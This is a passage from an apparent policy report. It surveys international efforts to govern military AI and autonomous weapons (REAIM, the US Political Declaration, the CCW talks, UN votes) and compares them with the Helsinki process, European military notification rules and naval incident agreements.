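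More than 90 governments sent representatives to the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, and over 60 endorsed its "Blueprint for Action". The United States did so again, but China did not. China may have objected to a passage calling for human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. That wording would cover attack-warning systems as well as the order to launch. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted human control over the decision alone, which is consistent with such an objection. China may also have disliked endorsing a text led by American allies.

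The third summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026, drew 85 countries, but only 35 signed its "Pathways to Action" on the day, according to Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Dawn, 2026). By July, the list of signatories in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, had grown to 45. It did not include the United States or China. Delegates told Waldersee that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint texts. Poland and the three Baltic states, which rely heavily on American protection against Russia, are also not on the list.

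A few months before the American refusal, US diplomats at the United Nations opposed a resolution on military AI. They warned that it could lead to centralised global control of the technology, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. That warning is the best guide to why the United States refused, and Kratsios has made the same complaint about civilian AI.

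The text that the two powers declined to endorse would have required very little of them. *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) does no more than "invite" governments, companies and others to follow its recommendations. These include testing systems before use, keeping records that investigators can follow, naming an official responsible for military AI and considering crisis-communication arrangements. An expert commission that the summits had set up had recommended a legally binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons and a permanent forum for dialogue, but RSIS found neither in the final text. The fall in endorsements therefore probably reflects relations between governments more than any burden the text would have placed on their armed forces.

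REAIM has no secretariat and no fixed calendar. The A Coruña meeting ended without any indication of whether a fourth would follow.

### The American declaration

The US State Department presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the summit in The Hague, then revised it with other governments and relaunched it in November 2023. Endorsing states undertake to:

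- review the legality of weapons that use AI;
- have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses;
- train personnel not to trust the software too readily;
- test each system for the specific uses they intend;
- keep the ability to shut a system down if it behaves in ways they did not intend.

These are political commitments, and the declaration provides no way to verify them. Nearly sixty states had endorsed it by late 2024, including most NATO members, Japan and South Korea, but China and Russia had not. The United States wrote the first draft alone and settled the final one with its partners, so a rival that signed would have accepted American standards for its own military.

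The declaration probably changed little in the United States, because the Pentagon already required most of these practices. It could matter more to a smaller army that buys AI systems without lawyers or engineers to examine them. The endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 and formed working groups to share methods, which is help such an army needs. The first version also included a commitment to human control in nuclear decisions. Dropping it from the final version made the declaration easier to endorse, but removed the commitment most relevant to relations between nuclear rivals.

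### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its rules are in separate protocols for weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties, including the United States, China, Russia, India and Israel. They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later created a formal expert group.

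Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what it does, though many people picture a humanoid robot. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), a drone that a pilot steers to its target is not autonomous, and an autonomous weapon need not use AI. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it attacks whatever matches a target profile, so the person responsible may not know exactly what it will hit, or when.

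The CCW works by consensus. At its 2021 Review Conference most countries wanted to negotiate binding rules, but Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead, which attracted little support. China was listed among the countries in favour of a ban, but only on *use*, which would still let it develop autonomous weapons and keep them ready. China has also proposed a very narrow definition of these weapons, which requires, among other things, that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so banning it would barely restrict their armies.

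The expert group's 2024 and 2025 drafts would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, for example because the user could not anticipate or limit their effects. They would permit the rest under conditions, such as limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an attack. The prohibition would add little for a government that takes existing law seriously, since the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons. Most of the new restraint would come from the conditions, or from a broader prohibition. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), for example, wants to prohibit all autonomous weapons that directly target people.

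On 5 September 2026 the experts agreed on a text, which AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes as a definition of the weapons and a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The text was not public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement. The experts had settled elements of a possible instrument but had not decided whether it should be legally binding.

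That decision fell to the Review Conference in Geneva, which ran from 16 November until after 4 a.m. on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a rule book, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, InfoCom reports, and some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

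The conference gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Campaigners called the mandate watered down. Guterres had wanted governments to finish a treaty by the end of 2026.

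The campaigners have reason to be suspicious of the verb "elaborate", since the parties also used it in 2021, when they gave the experts the task of drawing up "possible measures". In 2026 the task is to elaborate an instrument, and the experts start from a text that all the parties have accepted. The drafting has made real progress, but the three governments that resisted binding rules in November had also resisted them five years earlier, and any of them can do so again in 2028.

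A protocol to the CCW binds only the states that consent to it, so the United States or Russia could let the others write one and then stay out. Their resistance suggests that they expect a treaty to harm their interests even if they do not join, through criticism, pressure from allies or its influence on how courts read existing law. They may also want to avoid years of questions from diplomats about why they have not joined.

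### Votes in the General Assembly

Supporters of new rules have used the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, to show how few governments oppose them. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 by 164 votes to 5. Russia and India voted against and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia argued that the resolution would undermine the expert group in Geneva, the one forum where Russia could block a treaty alone.

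The table gives the votes of the full Assembly. The first figure comes from Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024), the second from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and the other two from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | Major powers |
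|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | United States for; Russia against |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | United States and Russia against |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | United States, Russia, Britain and France against; China and India abstained |
| Military AI in general, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | United States and Russia against |

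The biggest change is in the American vote. The United States had also supported the 2024 resolution on military AI in general, but it did not support the 2025 version, which mainly arranged informal talks in Geneva. Those talks placed no limit on any weapon, so the switch reflects the Trump administration's view of international bodies more than a new military need.

Support for rules on autonomous weapons has hardly changed. In the UN General Assembly's First Committee, 161 states voted in favour in 2024 (Stop Killer Robots, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, 2024), 156 in 2025 and 163 in October 2026. The request has become firmer, however. The 2025 resolution urged the Geneva experts to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. The ICRC describes the 2026 resolution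 as a call to negotiate an instrument. About three weeks after that vote, states in Geneva, where decisions require consensus, agreed on a mandate that did not promise a negotiation.

The resolution on AI in nuclear command was the least popular of the four. All nine nuclear-armed states voted against it or abstained, though several of them, including the United States, Britain and France, had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. These states may have withheld support because the resolution differed from their promises on exactly what humans must control.

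### What "human control" would forbid

Almost every text on military AI calls for some human role, but the wording differs in how much it rules out. Suppose a commander sends fifty drones to attack tanks. Each drone searches an area, identifies tanks with an image-recognition model and attacks them without further human approval.

| Text | Wording | What the wording would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | "Appropriate care", within a "responsible human chain of command and control" | Sending the drones with no commander who answers for the result |
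| REAIM, 2026 | Decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement | Letting software choose the tanks while an officer approves each one without looking |
| Geneva drafts, 2024 and 2025 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Releasing the drones where nobody can foresee or limit what they will hit |
| Stop Killer Robots' proposal | No autonomous weapons that target people or escape meaningful human control | Sending the drones to hunt soldiers instead of tanks |

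The REAIM wording restrains officers from relying too much on software that recommends targets, but oddly it has no equally clear rule for drones that attack without first recommending a target to a person. For those drones, the degree of human involvement need only be "appropriate", and the army using them decides what that means.

American officials have long preferred the term "judgment" to "control". The Pentagon's directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who studies the area, confirms that it contains only enemy tanks and limits the attack to twenty minutes has used judgment, even though she controls nothing after launch. American officials argue that direct control can make matters worse. A ship's missile defences must fire faster than a sailor can react, and a tired operator with a poor video link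 may hit the wrong vehicle when a weapon guided by a good sensor would not.

Supporters of "control" reply that the commander's judgement covers only what she knew at launch. If a bus full of refugees joins the road ten minutes later, she needs a way to call the drones back. The word "context-appropriate" lets both sides accept the same sentence, because an army can argue that a decision at launch was enough control in its context. A limit of twenty minutes or five square kilometres would be much harder to argue around, so the second part of the Geneva drafts matters more than the phrase.

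For nuclear weapons, states disagree over which part of the system humans must control. The 2025 resolution demands "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It would rule out AI systems that run early-warning networks or relay orders without human supervision, which the narrower Lima statement would allow. In October 2026, an Indian delegate told the First Committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). India had abstained on the resolution's wider wording a year earlier. Nuclear-armed states seem ready to promise that no AI system will order a launch, but not to let others set rules for the AI systems that inform that decision.

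### A treaty without the military powers

Most governments want binding rules, but the Geneva forum cannot adopt them without Russia and the United States, so some campaigners want to leave the forum. Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2021 that willing states had negotiated the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions independently. Such states could agree first and then press the others to follow, which had largely worked for mines, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. A treaty would also shrink the market for the weapons, and an army that used them would struggle to operate beside allies who had given them up.

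The usual reply is that such a treaty would bind only countries like Panama and Ireland, which were not going to deploy swarms of autonomous drones anyway. The countries that might deploy them would not join, and any member that went to war with one of those countries would be at a disadvantage.

The mine ban contradicts the first half of this reply. In 1996 the CCW's parties could agree only to restrict anti-personnel mines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban, which they signed in Ottawa in 1997. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined, but more than 160 other states did, and they destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Finland had relied on mines to defend its long border with Russia, yet it joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million. It gave up a weapon its army wanted, which is strong evidence that the treaty constrained it.

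Civilians benefited too, although how much the treaty helped is uncertain. Researchers recorded about 25 mine casualties a day worldwide in 1999 and nine a day in 2013. Mine clearance and the end of several wars also contributed to the decline, and casualties later rose again with the wars in Syria, Yemen, Myanmar and Ukraine.

Later events have supported the second half of the reply more than the first. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania decided they needed mines again, and all five had left the treaty by February 2026, after giving the required six months' notice. The treaty had constrained them for years and made them leave openly, but it no longer kept them from having mines once a neighbour that had not joined looked dangerous enough.

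Treaties of this kind have also affected some countries that did not join them. The United States never joined the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, but Textron, the last American company making them, stopped in 2016 and blamed the political difficulty of getting sales approved. The effect did not extend to existing stocks, and in 2023 the United States sent old cluster shells to Ukraine, which was short of ammunition and had not joined the ban either.

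The nuclear ban treaty of 2017 is a harder test, because all nine nuclear-armed states reject it. They boycotted its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026. The treaty's 75 parties used the meeting to call on those states to keep their weapons under human control, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. Melissa Parke, who leads the campaign behind the treaty, argued that it was influencing the nuclear powers anyway. She cited a new British inquiry into nuclear test veterans and a French law that had just widened compensation for victims. Both may help people harmed by the tests, but neither limits nuclear weapons, and their timing alone does not show that the treaty caused them.

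The CCW has one success that includes the great powers. In 1995 its parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. China joined the ban, although a Chinese state company had recently offered such a laser for sale. Russia and eventually the United States joined too. But blinding lasers had modest military value, since a soldier who can aim a laser at someone's eyes can usually shoot him. The protocol also left armies free to use lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs, which they valued far more. Autonomous drones are already useful in war, so the great powers would give up much more by banning them.

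Autonomous weapons would also be harder to police than mines. Investigators can identify a mine from the wounds and fragments it leaves, but a drone that chose its own target may leave the same wreckage as one a pilot steered. An army can also switch a drone between the two modes with software. States outside a treaty would suffer less damage to their reputations if nobody could prove they had used autonomous weapons. A treaty among willing states might therefore constrain its members and some of their suppliers, but the earlier bans give little reason to expect it to restrain the United States or China in a crisis between them.

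Supporters of binding rules on autonomous weapons could seek a General Assembly vote, rather than wait for consensus in Geneva or settle for a treaty among willing states. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and the General Assembly adopted the text by vote a few days later. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The 163 votes for the October 2026 resolution would be enough to try the same with autonomous weapons. Some of those governments might not join the resulting treaty, since only about 100 supported binding rules in Geneva the following month, and voting for a resolution does not oblige a government to give up a weapon.

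## The Helsinki process and military notification in Europe

It is too early to tell whether promises made in the AI forums would survive a serious quarrel, because the forums are only a few years old, but the Helsinki process has a record of about fifty years. In 1975 the Soviet Union, the United States and 33 other states signed the Helsinki Final Act, a political commitment on borders, military exercises, trade and human rights. They kept meeting to argue about who was honouring it, and in 1986 they agreed to inspections of military exercises that no signatory could refuse. The human rights promises probably helped opposition movements in Eastern Europe, though scholars disagree about how much. The military rules made exercises less alarming while neither side wanted a war, but they did not prevent Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

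### What each side wanted

The Soviet Union first proposed a European security treaty in 1954, with the United States as only an observer. The Soviets hoped to secure the status quo in Europe, according to the introduction to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*. NATO's members would agree to talks only if the United States and Canada were full participants and the agenda included human rights and contacts between people in East and West. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) opened in Helsinki in July 1973. Every European state except Albania took part, including neutral countries such as Switzerland and Sweden.

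Moscow mainly wanted the West to accept the borders left by the Second World War, including the one between the two German states. It got most of this. In the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975), the signatories called one another's frontiers "inviolable" and promised not to attack them. But they also agreed that frontiers could change "by peaceful means and by agreement". American negotiators helped draft that clause, according to a government summary in the Ford Library. The clause left room for German reunification, which came about by agreement in 1990.

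In return, the communist governments promised to respect freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and confirmed that individuals had a right to know and act on their rights. They may not have expected these promises to constrain them much, since another principle ruled out intervention in a state's internal affairs. Anatoly Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled in his memoirs that some Soviet leaders worried about the human rights passages. Foreign minister Andrei Gromyko reassured them that they would remain masters in their own house. Many Americans also expected little from the promises, and accused President Ford of accepting Soviet control of Eastern Europe in exchange for them.

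The signatories kept the Final Act out of treaty law by making it ineligible for registration with the UN, and its wording also suggests that they did not mean it to be legally binding. They undertook to "fulfil in good faith" their obligations under international law, but only to "pay due regard to and implement" the Final Act. Yet Ford, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and most of the other leaders signed it in person, so no government could later dismiss it as the work of junior officials. Each state also promised to publish the text and make it widely known. Soviet newspapers printed it in full, which gave Soviet citizens an official copy of what their government had promised.

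### Follow-up meetings

The signatories scheduled only one further meeting, in Belgrade in 1977, where they would arrange the next. Western delegates there criticised the treatment of dissidents, and Soviet delegates called this interference. After five months the participants had agreed on little except to meet again in Madrid in 1980. The agreement to meet again was still useful, because a government that jailed a dissident now knew when and where other governments would ask about it. The US-China AI talks of 2024, by contrast, lapsed after one round with no date set for the next.

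The Madrid meeting lasted almost three years, through the Soviet war in Afghanistan and martial law in Poland. Decisions required consensus, so the Soviet Union could keep criticism of itself out of any agreed text. But Western governments could also block a conference on disarmament in Europe, which Moscow wanted. In September 1983 the two sides agreed on a package that included a conference in Stockholm on military confidence-building and further meetings on human rights.

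The next review, in Vienna from 1986 to 1989, produced a similar bargain. The Soviet Union wanted to host a human rights conference in Moscow, and Western governments said they would agree only if Soviet conduct improved. Before the Vienna meeting ended, Soviet authorities had released hundreds of political prisoners and stopped jamming foreign radio stations. The participants also agreed to answer each other's questions about human rights cases.

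The broad agenda made these bargains possible, but it also let a dispute over one subject hold up all the others. In 1982, the Madrid meeting adjourned for eight months because of a dispute over martial law in Poland.

### Monitoring groups and the "Helsinki effect"

In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten other Soviet citizens founded a group in Moscow to report breaches of the Final Act to the governments that had signed it. Similar groups followed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In January 1977, dissidents in Czechoslovakia published Charter 77, which called on their government to keep its promises under the Final Act and two UN human rights treaties. These groups had no power over officials, but they documented cases that Western delegates could raise in Belgrade and Madrid. The US Congress set up a commission to monitor compliance, and activists in New York founded Helsinki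 Watch, which grew into Human Rights Watch.

Soviet authorities responded with arrests. A court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp followed by five years of exile, and in 1982 the members of the Moscow group who were still free dissolved it. About 51,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1979, but fewer than 1,000 were able to leave in 1984. An observer that year could reasonably have concluded that the human rights promises barely constrained the Soviet government.

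The political scientist Daniel Thomas nevertheless argues, in his 2001 book *The Helsinki Effect*, that the promises changed how communist governments behaved. On his account, those governments signed because they wanted recognition and better economic ties with the West, and did not expect to have to change much at home. But the text gave scattered critics a common cause that their own leaders had endorsed. The critics' reports helped persuade Western governments to make better relations depend on human rights. Eastern governments then had to choose between repression, which damaged those relations, and tolerance, which let the opposition grow. Thomas also argues that the new standards influenced Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms after he became Soviet leader in 1985.

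Other scholars think the Final Act mattered much less. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth emphasise economic decline. Soviet growth had slowed, the army and support for allies were expensive, and the country was cut off from much of the technology that was making Western companies more productive. A Soviet leader facing these problems would have had good reason to seek better relations with the West even if Brezhnev had not signed the Final Act in 1975. Archie Brown, a historian of Soviet politics, gives more weight to Gorbachev himself, since another leader might have responded to the same decline with more repression.

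The timing supports these explanations. Conditions in the Soviet Union improved little for a decade after Helsinki, then changed quickly under Mikhail Gorbachev. Romania's government made the same promises but remained harshly repressive until a revolution overthrew it in December 1989. But economic decline does not explain why Poland and Czechoslovakia had organised oppositions ready to negotiate with their governments that year. In Czechoslovakia, many of the negotiators came from Charter 77, including Václav Havel, one of its founders, who became president.

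The evidence therefore supports a modest version of Thomas's argument, that the Final Act helped dissidents organise and gave Western governments specific things to ask for. It does not show that communist rule would have lasted without the Act. The National Defense University, an American military college, ranks Helsinki among the most successful campaigns of the Cold War in its foreword to a history of the process. This implies that Western governments had planned the outcome, but few of them had such a plan in 1975.

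Much of the pressure came from citizens who could quote the text to their own officials, which is impossible with the Shenzhen understanding on military AI because it is unwritten. Even a published text might achieve little in China, where the authorities can punish people who organise to enforce it, as Soviet authorities did.

### From notice to inspection

An army preparing to invade can look much like an army on exercise. In 1968 the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, held exercises in and around Czechoslovakia in the months before it invaded. If governments announce their exercises in advance, neighbours have less reason to fear harmless ones and can treat an unannounced exercise as a warning sign. Smaller European countries, which had few other ways of finding out what the great powers' armies were doing, pressed in Helsinki for a rule requiring such notice.

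The notification measure in the 1975 Final Act was weak. Signatories promised 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, but described the measure as voluntary. The Soviet Union had to report only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers, and each host could decide whether to invite observers. In September 1981, while the Solidarity trade union was challenging the government of Poland, the Soviet Union held an exercise nearby with about 100,000 troops. It announced the exercise but left out the number of troops, which the Final Act required it to give.

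The conference that the Madrid meeting had arranged opened in Stockholm in January 1984. NATO wanted lower thresholds, 45 days' notice and inspections on the ground. The Soviet Union and its allies preferred general declarations, and the two sides argued for eighteen months about which kind of agreement to write. Agreement became likely only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union indicated it would accept inspections on its territory. The delegates stopped the conference clock on 19 September, their deadline, and finished three days later.

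Under the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), a state that doubts whether another is complying can name an area and demand to inspect it. The host must reply within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36 hours of the request. It cannot delay the inspection by disputing the reasons for the request. Up to four inspectors then have 48 hours to survey the area from the ground, the air or both, and their government sends its report to all the signatories. The host may keep the inspectors out of sensitive sites and need not accept more than three inspections a year. Inspections by allies could have used up that quota, so the signatories agreed not to use their alliances to circumvent the inspection system.

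Like the Final Act, the measures were only "politically binding". American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. This was a real change in conduct, because Soviet governments had for decades rejected inspections on their soil as a form of spying. Gorbachev's wish for better relations probably explains much of the change, as it does the improvement in human rights. But the Stockholm rules gave all the other signatories, including neutral countries with no satellites of their own, a right to inspect.

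In early 1990 the participating states spent three weeks discussing their military doctrines, and later that year they combined the Stockholm measures with new ones in the first Vienna Document, according to the text in the archive of CVCE, a research centre in Luxembourg. They have revised it several times since, and the current edition is the *Vienna Document 2011*, published by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which the CSCE became in 1995. Its first measure is a yearly exchange of information about each state's armed forces. Navies remained largely outside these rules and relied on separate agreements about incidents at sea.

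| | Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm Document, 1986 | Vienna Document, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises that states must announce | More than 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | At least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | At the host's discretion | Compulsory from 17,000 troops | Compulsory from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspections | None | Up to three a year, with no right of refusal | The same, plus visits to check the information on military units |

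Governments can decline some visits to military units. The rules, as published by FAS, an association of American scientists, allow a state to declare a unit unavailable up to five times a year, for no more than 30 days in total.

The thresholds also leave gaps. A government can divide one large exercise into several smaller ones, or report a figure just below the limit. Russia and Belarus said that their 2017 Zapad exercise involved 12,700 troops, 300 below the threshold for inviting observers, but NATO governments believed the true number was far higher. Since 1986, the rules have also made an exception for exercises held without advance notice to the troops involved. The host has to announce these only when they begin, and has to invite observers only if they last more than 72 hours. The exception allows armies to test whether their troops are ready, but it also covers a sudden move towards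 a border.

### Russia's build-up in February 2022

A state can also ask another about unannounced troop movements. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) summarises the Vienna Document's procedure for unusual military activity. A worried government sends questions, and the government it asks must answer within 48 hours. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the first government can call a meeting with the other, and then a meeting of all the participating states. The United States and China have announced no similar duty to answer questions about AI incidents.

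Ukraine had already tried the procedure in 2014, when it asked about Russian troops near its border. Russia failed to provide detailed information, according to the American mission to the OSCE. When Ukraine asked again in April 2021, Russia replied that it was not carrying out any significant activity that it was required to report, according to the Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE*. Most of the troops then went home, but much of their equipment stayed near Ukraine.

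On 11 February 2022, as Russian forces massed again, Ukraine asked Russia exactly where its forces were operating, which units and weapons were involved, and when the activity would end, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine requests OSCE meeting over Russia's military build-up*. Russia circulated a letter a few hours after the deadline. Ukraine refused to treat it as a reply because it was late and did not address the questions, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne. The Baltic states had put similar questions to Belarus about a joint exercise with Russia. Defense News' *Ukraine joins Baltic nations in OSCE query of Russian troop movements* (2022) reports that Belarus said the exercise was too small to fall under the reporting rules.

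Representatives of 44 states attended consultations the following week, but Russia did not. It also missed a meeting of all the participating states on 18 February. In the record of that meeting, OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022), Ukraine estimated that Russia had between 126,500 and 150,000 troops near the Ukrainian border and in Crimea. The United States estimated 169,000 to 190,000, up from about 100,000 on 30 January, but its figure included internal security units and Russian-led forces in eastern Ukraine.

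Several delegations urged Russia to host a visit and open its territory to inspectors. Germany, speaking also for France, said that Russia had contested the legitimacy of the procedure. Sweden replied that a state cannot decide for itself whether a neighbour's concern is justified. Canada complained that Russia routinely inspected other countries while doing as little as possible in return. Nobody at the meeting could compel Russia to answer, and it invaded Ukraine on 24 February.

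Notification is meant to prevent a war that starts because one side misreads the other. In February 2022 Russia was preparing an attack, and a truthful answer about its troops would have helped Ukraine to resist it. Inspections would probably have added little. Satellite pictures already showed the troops, and Western governments disagreed about whether Vladimir Putin would order them to attack, which inspectors could not have determined.

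The procedure put Russia's refusal on record with the governments that later had to decide how to respond to the invasion. But the refusal was a poor warning, because Russia had also given an empty answer in April 2021 and had not invaded then. Its neighbours could have learned more from its silence in February 2022 if it had answered such questions fully in quieter years.

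## Naval incident agreements between rivals

The European notification rules largely excluded navies, so rival countries made separate agreements about how their fleets should behave when they met at sea. After the United States and the Soviet Union signed one in 1972, dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft became much less common. The United States and China signed one in 1998 and added detailed non-binding rules in 2014, but Chinese fighters continued to make dangerous passes at American patrol aircraft, far more often in some years than in others. The 1998 agreement is as binding as the 1972 one, so legal form cannot explain why the results differed.

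| Arrangement | Legally binding | Detailed rules for encounters | Regular review of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yearly, between the two navies |
| US-China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, 1998 | Yes | No | Yearly, with extra working groups |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, 2014 | No | Yes | None of its own |
| US-China memorandum on air and maritime encounters, 2014 | No | Yes | At meetings under the 1998 agreement |

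### The 1972 rules

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes how American and Soviet crews tried to frighten each other in the 1960s. Captains steered their ships at each other to see who would turn first, pilots flew low over ships, and crews shone searchlights onto the other side's bridges. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber made several close passes at the aircraft carrier USS Essex, then crashed into the sea, killing everyone on the plane.

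The United States had proposed talks two months earlier, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. Naval staffs then needed only two sessions of nine days each. Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits this speed to a practical discussion that stayed out of the political limelight. The main rules, as FAS and Pedrozo summarise them, were:

- ships watching another ship must keep far enough away to avoid a collision;
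- ships must not get in the way of a formation, or of a carrier launching aircraft;
- crews must not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or light up their bridges;
- pilots must approach with caution and must not perform aerobatics over ships;
- ships must use agreed signals when they manoeuvre near each other;
- each side must normally give three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.

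A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships. Crews could usually see whether the other side was obeying, so the agreement needed no inspectors. It set no minimum distance between ships or aircraft because the Americans refused the Soviet negotiators' request for one.

Some of this was a coordination problem, since two captains on converging courses both need to know who will turn. But much of the harassment was deliberate, so each navy also had to give up a way to pressure the other.

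### How far incidents fell

Supporters of the agreement usually cite a fall from about 100 incidents a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer, takes these figures from an article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral. He cites no Navy dataset and does not define an incident, so they are best treated as a rough American estimate. Other Americans who worked with the agreement also remember a large fall. John Lehman, the US navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

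The agreement may not deserve all the credit. Relations were already improving, and Washington and Moscow signed their first nuclear arms limits the same week. Soviet harassment had also dropped sharply from late 1968 through 1969 without any agreement, before increasing again in 1970 (Redden and Saunders, *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, 2012). Moscow could evidently restrain its crews when it wanted to, and it had its own reasons to do so. During the negotiations, a Soviet interpreter privately told the Americans that naval leaders worried about young captains who lacked the maturity or skill to operate so close to US ships.

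Still, better relations cannot explain why incidents stayed rare after relations collapsed. Lehman was speaking five years after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and during an arms race. In 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in the Arab-Israeli war, and Pedrozo records no serious incident between them.

The best evidence that the agreement changed behaviour comes from practices that stopped after a complaint. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the procedure in the agreement. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports that the American commander in the Pacific recalled telling the Soviets to "cut it out", and that they did. Lehman said in 1983 that the Americans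 had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after Soviet officers raised the matter. These accounts come from Americans who valued the agreement, but they describe specific changes in behaviour during one of the worst periods of the Cold War.

Zhang, a Chinese historian of the negotiations, is more skeptical, arguing that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation without easing the tension between the two countries. That is a fair account of its limits, though two navies can avoid collisions even while that tension persists.

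### The yearly review

Delegations from the two navies met for a review every year, alternately in Washington and Moscow. Vice Admiral John Weinel led the Americans at the first review, in Washington in May 1973, and Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, a senior officer on the Soviet naval staff, led the Soviets. Weinel told his delegation not to look for secrets and to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right. When an airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage and Alekseyev asked where it was, Weinel replied, for reasons he never understood, that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was.

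Before the annual review, either side could send complaints through its naval attaché, the officer who represents a navy at an embassy. At the review, the delegations went through the past year's encounters one by one. American crews photographed close passes and recorded their positions, so a Soviet admiral could see what his captain had done rather than take the Americans' word for it. The meetings were private, which made it easier to admit a mistake.

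The review nearly lapsed in 1980. Soviet forces had invaded Afghanistan the previous December, and in April the Americans complained of eight incidents around the USS Harlan County, a landing ship they had sent to observe Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how Pentagon officials considered postponing the meeting in Moscow or moving it to Vienna. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets could call this a breach and insist on renegotiating the agreement, and that the review was where the United States was supposed to raise such complaints.

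The Americans went to Moscow in May but declined the lavish social programme. This offended their Soviet hosts, who kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan. Previous Soviet visitors to the United States had toured New York, but the following year's delegation visited a home and garden shop in Virginia.

The agreement's legal form mattered, since Cifrino could argue that missing a meeting might put the whole agreement at risk. But the people he persuaded already had complaints they wanted to deliver. The Soviet navy had its own reason to keep meeting. It was the only Soviet service that dealt directly with its American counterpart, and Redden and Saunders suggest that this prestige may have helped it compete for money at home.

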